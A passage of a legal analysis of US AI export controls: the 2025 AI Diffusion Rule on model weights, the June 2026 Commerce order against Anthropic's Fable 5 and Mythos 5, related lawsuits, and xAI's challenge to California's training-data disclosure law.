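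The reasoning was that a spy has no motive to steal a model weaker than one that is free to download. Judge Richey had refused to consider a similar argument about Karn's diskette. The 2025 rule accepted the argument, but only for whole classes of models. It compared two operation counts and ignored Calder's own test results. If matching the open model would take only 1.2 × 10^26 operations, Calder's model would stay under export control even if it scored worse than the open model on every benchmark.

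A developer could apply this test itself, relying on guidance from the bureau or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department. It could also ask the bureau to classify its model. Such a classification was the closest the rule came to a decision about an individual model, and it depended on a calculation.

### Who held the weights, and how securely

For closed models above the compute threshold, the outcome depended on the recipient. Calder's options would also have depended on its being an American company.

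| What Calder does with its model | Position under the rule |
|---|---|
| Sells access over the internet to a Brazilian bank | No licence needed, because the rule did not restrict hosted access |
| Stores the weights on its own servers in Brazil | No licence needed if the site meets the security conditions |
| Sends the weights to a French bank's data centre in Singapore | No licence needed, on the same conditions |
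| Sends the weights to a Brazilian bank | Licence needed, and the bureau presumes that it will refuse |
| Publishes the weights for everyone, including the Brazilian bank | No licence needed |

The second and third rows rely on a licence exception, a standing permission that a company can use without applying. It covered recipients headquartered in the United States or 18 favoured places, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. India, Israel and Poland were not on the list. These recipients could keep the weights almost anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

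Under the security conditions, an outside assessor had to certify the data centre every year, the server rooms could not have windows, and the operator had to vet anyone with unescorted access. The weights had to sit on devices that held no other organisation's data. If a connection was fast enough to leak the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. A two-terabyte file would leak in six months at about 127 kilobytes a second.

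Validated end-user status mainly allowed data-centre operators that the bureau had approved in advance to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. It did not give them a general right to receive other companies' weights. They could store weights above the compute threshold only in the favoured places, or at secure sites elsewhere that belonged to companies from those places.

Everyone else needed an individual licence. The bureau presumed it would refuse one if the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered outside the favoured places. This presumption was weaker than a ban, but the regulation listed no facts that would overcome it. The bureau explained that it had to check whether each recipient had adequate security and might pass the weights on. It also named the model's performance as a general factor in its licensing decisions, so Calder could have submitted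 its safety tests, but the rule gave them no particular importance.

There is a reasonable case for ignoring the test results, because Calder and its evaluator tested the model as Calder would release it, and a thief could strip out the safeguards and train the model further. Tests on a model with its safeguards removed would be better evidence, and the rule could have given credit for those. The bureau chose to control who held the weights, which is easier to check than what a model might do after someone has altered it.

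### Exports that never leave the country

US export law also covers some transfers inside the United States. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code in the United States to a foreign person. The law treats this release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

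Without an exemption, Calder would have needed a licence before an Indian engineer on a work visa could open the weights file in its California office. The 2025 rule exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or another favoured place. It would not have exempted the same engineer working in California for the subsidiary of an Indian company.

Whether access to a model is an export depends largely on what counts as a release. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the regulations exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export, and that the bureau explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly, or having potential access to it, is not necessarily a release. Opening the weights is probably a release, because the weights are the technology, but a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees them. The 2025 rule avoided the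 question by not restricting hosted access, whereas the department's June 2026 order against Anthropic treated access itself as an export.

### What a court could have reviewed

If the rule had survived, Calder would have struggled to get a judge to review its main complaints. Companies usually challenge a federal rule under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), arguing that it is arbitrary or that the agency skipped the proper procedure. But the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the 2025 rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts the functions officials carry out under it from the APA's provisions on rule-making and judicial review (50 U.S.C. 4821). The Bureau relied on this exemption to put the rule into effect before the public could comment.

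The exemption rules out Calder's best arguments: that compute is a poor guide to danger, that the bureau gave two figures for the same allowance, and that it refused a licence without reading the test results. A court might find all three persuasive and still have no power to act on them. Kanan could raise his objection with the bureau, but he could not have based an ordinary lawsuit on it.

Constitutional claims would probably remain available, as they did for Karn. The licence had the defects that troubled Judge Fletcher in *Bernstein*: officials had wide discretion, and applicants had no ordinary appeal to a court. But a facial challenge under *Lakewood* also requires a close tie to expression, and the 2025 rule did not restrict publication. A developer who, like Bernstein, wanted to publish its work would have had no restriction to challenge.

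The best plaintiff might have been a laboratory that wanted to share unpublished weights with a few safety researchers in India. It could argue, much as Bernstein did, that this was an exchange of ideas among scientists. The government would reply that the laboratory could publish the weights instead, but that reply would be hard to reconcile with its concern about theft. Calder, with a commercial customer in Brazil, would have a weaker claim and would probably lose under rational-basis review.

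The other possibility is an ultra vires claim, that an official acted outside the powers granted by statute. Calder could cite the statute's policy that controls should focus on technologies "capable of being used to pose a serious national security threat", and argue that its model is not one of them. A judge would probably treat this as the arbitrariness argument again, because the statute lets the department decide which technologies pose such a threat. A foreign developer could argue that Congress never meant American export law to apply to a model trained abroad on imported chips. That argument is better because it concerns the limits of the department's power, but the bureau had already applied similar rules to foreign-made chips.

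The claim would also be weaker against the 2025 rule than against the June 2026 order. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) writes that the order appears to be the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Weights are a file that someone can copy and carry abroad, so they fit the ordinary idea of an export much better than a model itself does.

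### Withdrawal by press release

On 13 May 2025 the bureau announced the rescission of the rule, arguing that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May, so nobody ever had to apply for a licence under category 4E091. The bureau planned to formalise the rescission in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and to issue a replacement later, but it gave no timetable, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, pointed out in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* that the bureau had not specifically addressed the controls on model weights.

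Some exporters found this worse than either keeping or repealing the rule. Felice Laird, a trade compliance consultant and former Commerce Department official, said at an advisory committee meeting, "Either fix it or don't" (Export Compliance Daily, *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say*, 2025). She would have advised a client to follow the rules as published.

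Sources disagree about whether the rule still exists. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as "now defunct" in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, and the Harvard Law Review essay treats it as rescinded. But the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that the department had not formally removed the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations by mid-2026, although it was not enforcing it. In July 2026, the *Federal Register*'s online entry for the rule linked to a planned action to rescind it but recorded no repeal.

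In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the press release was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, so the policy of not enforcing the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule could not formally take effect until the department submitted it to Congress. Pillsbury, a law firm, reads this to mean that the AI Diffusion Rule remains legally in effect. Holland & Knight (2026) thinks the practical impact is probably limited, because the office cannot force the bureau to enforce anything.

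It appears that the rule was still law in mid-2026 but nobody was applying it. That left a developer with little to challenge, as Bernstein had found in 2003, but still at some risk, because a later administration could enforce the text without writing a new rule. When the department acted against particular models in June 2026, it sent a letter to one company and did not use category 4E091.

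## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the exemption that followed

The letter to Anthropic took two of its Claude models off the market worldwide. It was an is-informed letter, a notice that one company needs an export licence for stated items. It set no compute threshold and named no other developer, so Anthropic needed an exemption only from an order addressed to itself. Anthropic got one in 18 days by negotiating with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and did not sue. One of its customers sued but dropped the case about a week after the order ended. No court is known to have ruled on whether the order was legal.

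### From a voluntary review to a shutdown

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of powerful new AI models. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early, as S&P Global (2026) reported. According to *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece in Transformer, the White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Agencies had until August to design a formal process for assessing what models can do in cyberattacks, and none was in place when Anthropic released its next models a week after the order.

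Anthropic released those models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They have the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

Then researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The company immediately needed a licence to send either model abroad or to release it to any foreign person, including its foreign employees in the United States. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the letter included a threat of prosecution. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time,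 so it switched both models off for everyone.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small group of security partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US institutions, once Anthropic had reconnected them |
| 1 July | The general public | The same US institutions, while Anthropic and the government discussed adding others |

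The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw and that the letter did not explain the security concern. If Sacks is right, Anthropic had informal notice and a chance to respond, which would weaken any claim that the department denied it a hearing.

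They also disagree about how serious the flaw was. Sacks thought it could give users a working cyberweapon. Anthropic tested the reported method and found that weaker models already on the market, including several of its own, could do the same things. It argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, and that a general standard of recalling products over narrow flaws would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

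### What Anthropic showed and what it promised

Lutnick granted the first exemption on 26 June. In a letter that Axios saw and reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" in the talks and found that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that there were more than 100 of these organisations, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, which stayed restricted.

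This sequence makes more sense as a judgement about recipients than about safeguards, because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and came back first. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would end up in the wrong hands. Semafor had reported that officials were concerned about partners with links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule had also depended on who held the weights, but its list of favoured places and its security conditions were public, whereas the annex was a list of names with no published criteria for joining it.

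On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had stronger evidence for its safeguards, at least by its own account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. The classifier stopped the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

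If CAISI thought the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, it is hard to say how much the new classifier contributed to the withdrawal. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to make sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in *Fortune*. By "alignment" he could have meant the classifier or the company's willingness to cooperate.

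Anthropic's promises went well beyond the reported flaw. The Indian Express (2026), citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. In its own announcement, Anthropic also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and earlier government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials could test them before a broad release. Some of this continued existing work, and Anthropic presented it as a voluntary commitment.

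The promise about future models is the most unusual part. Anthropic got two models released but accepted a continuing role for the government in models it had not yet built, whereas a company that wins an as-applied challenge gets its current model released without promising the government anything in return. Anthropic may well have wanted that role for the government anyway, since it had publicly called for the government to have the power to block unsafe releases.

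### Who decided, and by what standard

Lutnick signed the letters himself. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the June order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. He said the bureau had evaluated the risk of the model spreading, though the technical assessment was CAISI's job.

Ordinary export licences work differently, because the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the applications. They would therefore have had a say in granting Anthropic a licence, even though one department could impose the licence requirement on the company alone. The June letter told Anthropic how to apply for licences through the bureau's online system, but for a company with millions of foreign users, persuading Lutnick to change the requirement was much more practical than applying user by user.

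Six days after the order, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain it. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked for the criteria and timeline for lifting the requirement and for granting a licence, and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. The department had published none of this information, which a developer would need before applying for an exemption.

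This approach has some advantages. A Commerce Department spokesman told Semafor that the government had worked quickly to protect both security and American leadership in AI. It took two weeks, whereas officials in the 1990s had 90 days just to decide on an encryption licence or pass the application to the President. A detailed standard written in advance might also have missed a flaw that nobody expected.

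The exemption was never secure. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirement if circumstances changed. The exemption is also useless as a precedent. If Calder received the same letter, its compute total would be irrelevant, since a model trained with 10^25 operations could receive one too. Calder's clean test results would help in the negotiations, but it would not know what the results had to prove, to whom, or by when.

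### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of the first exemption, but only to a small group of partners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had shown the government the model's abilities, then limited the release at the government's request and shared the partners' names with officials. The company called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but said he did not like the government picking customers.

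No is-informed letter to OpenAI is known. For a few days the two companies were in much the same commercial position, but Anthropic had an order that it could have asked a court to set aside, while OpenAI had agreed to a request. A company that agrees to a request has little to sue over unless it can show that the request was really a threat. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress speech they dislike, but a developer could use that ruling only if the government was targeting its speech, or if releasing a model is itself speech.

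Evidence of a threat would be easier to find now. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the June executive order's path. Given that answer, a developer that skips the voluntary review can reasonably expect a letter from the bureau, even though it has broken no law.

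### Did the department have the power?

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has fairly regularly sent is-informed letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, requiring licences for sales to particular customers in China. These letters are private and often come before a public rule. The June order was unprecedented in its breadth because it covered every foreign person in the world.

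That breadth fits badly with one of the two provisions the department relied on. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Foreign spies would plausibly want a model good at finding software flaws, and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives the bureau's finding some factual basis. But that does not explain why a Canadian engineer working from Canada needed a licence. The Harvard Law Review essay on the order adds that the letter did not identify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

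The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, has no list of countries. It authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, including by informing a company that it needs a licence. But the government must have identified the technology through a process involving several agencies and public comment. The four House members asked whether the department had completed that process for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kessler's testimony that there was no interagency review suggests that it had not, which may be the clearest defect in the order. The department would presumably answer that interim controls are meant to take effect before the process is complete.

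Whatever the provision, the department can control only exports, and Anthropic's customers never receive the model. Rozenshtein separates three things that an order like this might control:

- The weights are the easiest case, but Anthropic keeps them on its own servers, so a control on them would mostly affect its foreign employees.
- Particular answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use something that is itself under export control, such as equipment for cyberattacks.
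- Access to the running model is the hardest to justify and is what the order restricted, since it applied to any use by any foreigner, however harmless the question.

The department's past guidance counts against it on whether remote use is an export. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of software as something other than an export, and that they were still on its website when it sent the letter. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Its supporters evidently thought the department lacked this power. Courts are wary of inferring much from a bill that has not become law, though, because Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt.

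The department's best argument is based on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers let a competitor copy much of what a model can do, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. That is a good answer under the present regulations, but it would be a poor reason for Congress to leave distillation alone.

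Another possible argument is that Fable 5 falls under the exclusion for published software. This seems weak because Anthropic never let its customers copy the model or pass it on, though the essay describes the argument as plausible because the model was on general sale.

The distinction between facial and as-applied challenges, which matters a great deal for a general rule, barely matters here because the order covers only two named models, so a court would have no other applications to consider. A developer could challenge section 744.22(b) itself, but the government would only have to give one example of a valid use, such as blocking a chip sale to a Chinese intelligence agency.

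A good argument about the word "export" might also fail because Congress has exempted these export controls from ordinary judicial review. A challenger has to bring an ultra vires claim instead, and in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) the Supreme Court confined such claims to cases where an agency has acted entirely beyond its powers and against a specific statutory prohibition. The failure to identify the technology first comes closest to meeting that standard. A judge could easily treat the rest as an arguable reading of a broad statute in a national security matter. Even Rozenshtein, who called the letter "standardless", thought the legal framework plausible on its face.

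### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for litigators, filed the only known suit against the order on 23 June. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* (D.D.C., No. 1:26-cv-02225), it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and stop the government from enforcing it. Legion used Fable 5 to build its product, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. It told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential" because it could not recover lost ground in such a fast-moving business, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

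According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act and its emergency economic powers, and that it interfered with a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion also cited a limit in the emergency powers statute that protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from trade controls. This argument would have been difficult to win because Lutnick had relied on the export statute, which has no such limit.

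A customer can be a better plaintiff than a developer. Anthropic wanted to settle with the administration, which will also judge its next model. While Legion's suit was pending, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Legion, a customer, had no such relationship to protect, and its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he sued because the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

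A customer has to work harder to show standing, however, because it must trace its injury to the government and not just to the developer. This was fairly easy for Legion, because the order itself barred its Canadian staff from the model. A customer whose employees were all American would have lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. It would have to argue, correctly, that the shutdown was a predictable result of the order. The remedy is also awkward, because under *CASA* a court could give Legion complete relief by letting Anthropic serve Legion alone, leaving everyone else cut off.

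Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims, days after the news that the government had rescinded the order. The court did not have to decide whether rescinding the order made the case moot, and no ruling on that question or the merits is known. A plaintiff that drops a case this early can ordinarily file it again.

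If Legion had continued its suit, the government would have argued that there was nothing left to block. Courts are sceptical when a defendant stops doing something only after someone sues. The defendant must normally make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not recur, and the remark Kessler made about tools ten days later would not have helped the government do so. But Legion had Fable 5 back, and a start-up has little reason to pay lawyers to establish a principle. In the encryption cases the government ended the litigation by relaxing the rule for everybody, whereas this time it relaxed the rule for one company and kept the power to send the same letter to any other.

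### The Pentagon's measures against the same company

Anthropic did sue over an earlier dispute with the administration, and in August 2026 it won most of its claims in a California court. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly explained the refusal, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and soon afterwards formally designated it a "supply chain risk".

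Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found these measures unlawful in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated 27 August. She held first that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and none of her reasons concerned whether Claude is safe in general. To prove retaliation, a plaintiff has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing regardless of the speech.

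The government's own statements made its motive easy to prove. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and the four-page memorandum behind the designation cited the company's hostility in the press. Officials also acted as if they did not believe the risk was real. Days before the measures, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and the day after the formal designation an under-secretary emailed Amodei saying they were "very close" to a contract.

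Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Official condemnation alone does not normally trigger due process protection, but it does when the government also takes away a legal right, here the right to compete for federal work. Anthropic was entitled to notice and a chance to reply beforehand, unless there was a real emergency. Lin thought a reply would have mattered because the memorandum rested on a mistake about the technology. It warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to a model once the department has deployed it, as the government eventually conceded.

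On the Administrative Procedure Act claims, Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the statutory definition of a supply chain risk and that the department had not seriously considered milder measures. Anthropic lost only its ultra vires claim against the President's directive and some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. Lin left the government free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

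If Anthropic had brought a similar suit over the June order, it could not have used the administrative claims, because Congress barred them for export controls. Retaliation would also have been harder to prove. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But Hegseth did not issue the order, and Lutnick could point to a report of a specific weakness and a willingness to lift the restriction once the company responded.

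The due process claim looks stronger. The order named one company and took effect immediately. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence, although the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The government would have had a better case for urgency than in February, because a model with a reported weakness was already in public use. Lin wanted evidence of a particular need for haste, and an unfixed flaw might well have justified a few days without a hearing, but it is much less clear that it would have justified 18 days.

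Even a win on this ground might not have put the models back on sale. When the only fault was procedural, the D.C. Circuit has left designations in place while the government gave the company its hearing. Lin set aside the Pentagon's designation because it was also wrong in substance.

Lin's ruling is also not final. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight it, and no appeal ruling in that case is known. The Pentagon had also used a second statute to exclude Anthropic, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, that court refused in April to suspend the exclusion in Anthropic's parallel case, weighing the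 "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial management of military technology during a war.

On 25 September a divided panel denied Anthropic's petitions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his statutory or constitutional authority, because weighing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The case was still open in mid-November.

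Lin ruled on a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion from defence procurement, so the two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The judges still differed sharply on how far to trust officials who cite national security. A California developer that received a letter like Lutnick's could probably sue in either San Francisco or Washington, since plaintiffs can usually sue federal officials where they live. Lin's decision would not bind another judge in San Francisco, but a lawyer would much prefer to file there.

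## xAI's suits against California's disclosure law and Colorado's AI Act

Unlike the orders against Anthropic, which named one company, state AI laws usually cover every developer of a certain kind. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued to stop two of them. It sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to describe their training data, and Colorado in April 2026 over a law against discrimination by AI systems. Neither law uses a compute threshold or keeps a model off the market. But the California case has produced a ruling on how much a developer must prove about its own product to escape a general rule, and in Colorado xAI used one of the law's exemptions as an argument against it.

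### What California makes developers publish

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since the start of 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to train the system on its website, covering at least twelve topics. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces the list from the court's order. Developers must name the sources or owners of the data, explain how the data serve the system's purpose, and give the number of data points, which may be a range. They must also say whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, whether they bought or licensed the data, when they collected them, how they cleaned them, and whether they used synthetic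 data.

Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, points out that the law has no size threshold and no general exemption for open-weight models. The law also covers people who substantially modify a system, including by fine-tuning, so a student who does this to someone else's small model and puts it online must provide a summary. It exempts only systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to fly aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

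AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expected the state's attorney general to enforce it through California's general unfair competition statute, and noted that the attorney general had not yet given guidance on how detailed a summary must be. OpenAI and Anthropic had both posted fairly general summaries. xAI posted its own the day after it sued, as a precaution, and said the summary disclosed no trade secrets.

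### The three claims

In January 2026 xAI asked for a preliminary injunction against California's disclosure law (*Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). It argued that the law violates the Constitution by taking xAI's trade secrets and compelling its speech, both as applied to xAI, and by being too vague, both on its face and as applied.

The first claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner works to protect. xAI said the sources, size and cleaning of its datasets are all trade secrets. Because publishing a secret destroys it, xAI argued that the law leaves the owner with nothing, and California offers no payment. xAI added that it should win even under a more flexible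 test, because it began investing in early 2023, before anyone introduced the bill, and could not have expected a state that protects trade secrets to eliminate xAI's.

The compelled-speech claim rests on the First Amendment right not to speak, which covers facts as well as opinions. When a state dictates what a company must publish, it regulates speech by its content, and courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such rules. xAI relied on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required social media companies to report on their content moderation.

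xAI also used AB 2013's exemptions against it. By excusing security, aviation and defence models but not, for example, a model for creative writing, it argued, California had decided that some ideas deserve secrecy and others do not. Sokhansanj thought this argument weak, because an exemption for defence is not obviously a judgement about anyone's viewpoint. xAI then cited the same exemptions in its taking claim, as an admission by California that information about training data is valuable. That is a better use of them, although a state might exempt air traffic software simply because consumers never choose it.

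The test for vagueness is whether an ordinary person can tell what a law requires and whether officials have some standard for enforcing it. xAI complained that AB 2013 defines neither "dataset" nor "data point", and that a company cannot know whether its summary should be 100 words or 100 pages long. Because the law's list of topics is not exhaustive, a developer could cover all twelve and still fail to comply.

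### What Judge Bernal found missing

Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court for central California, refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He first rejected the state's argument that xAI lacked standing, because the company faced a credible threat of enforcement. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had complied only in part and plainly wanted to disclose no more, while the state had declined to promise not to enforce the law against the company.

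The taking claim failed because xAI alleged too few facts. In the Ninth Circuit, a company claiming a trade secret must identify it precisely enough to distinguish it from what the industry already knows. According to PPC Land, Bernal accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret. But xAI had not alleged that it used any dataset its rivals lacked, that its datasets were notably larger or smaller than theirs, or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way. xAI also acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap. Bernal wrote that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it difficult to find in the company's favour, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

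The motion has the same weakness. To show why data sources matter, xAI gave a hypothetical in which most developers looking for legal data would use the courts' own websites, but a cleverer one might think of Justia, a free legal database. xAI wrote that its own models would be better trained "so long as" it used datasets that its competitors did not, but it described no such dataset.

This put xAI in an awkward position, because it had to tell a court about its secrets in order to protect them. Courts have a routine answer to that problem, which is to let a company file the sensitive part under seal. A sealed statement that a fifth of Grok's fine-tuning data came from one archive of engineering reports, that no rival had licensed it, and that naming its owner would send them all to the same door would have been the kind of evidence Bernal wanted. (The archive is invented.)

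The speech claim came closest to succeeding. AB 2013 makes companies address the public directly instead of reporting to an agency. Under a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling on drug companies, *Pharmaceutical Research & Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, such a duty generally gets strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Bernal found that the summaries probably are commercial speech, because they inform people choosing between AI products about those products. He also rejected xAI's theory that California wanted to influence Grok's answers by exposing biased data. The phrase about bias that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and no legislator had used it.

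Bernal then chose between two tests for commercial speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, a state has wide freedom to require disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial information. *Central Hudson* (1980), a form of intermediate scrutiny, requires the state to show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Bernal seemed inclined to think that AB 2013 would meet the *Zauderer* standard, but he used *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising.

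xAI lost even under the tougher test, which favoured it. In the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He accepted that later evidence might show that they could not, or that the law demands more than it needs to. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but to get a preliminary injunction it had to show that it was likely to win.

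Although xAI had brought the speech claim as applied to itself, very little of this reasoning depended on Grok, partly because of how xAI argued the case. Its main arguments were that consumers care about how a model performs, not what it trained on, and that outside test reports would help them more. Those arguments apply equally to every developer, so a court that accepted them would have had trouble explaining why only xAI should be excused.

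Bernal considered both facial and as-applied vagueness claims. He thought the law probably gives fair warning on its face, since its twelve topics explain what a high-level summary is and the Ninth Circuit has upheld standards that listed no factors. He also noted that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint. xAI had also asked whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from someone else. According to PPC Land, Bernal found this question too abstract for an as-applied claim because xAI had not alleged that it ran any such system. He left for later the discrepancy between the statute's reference to data used to "train" a system and its reference to data used in the system's "development", which is potentially a much larger set.

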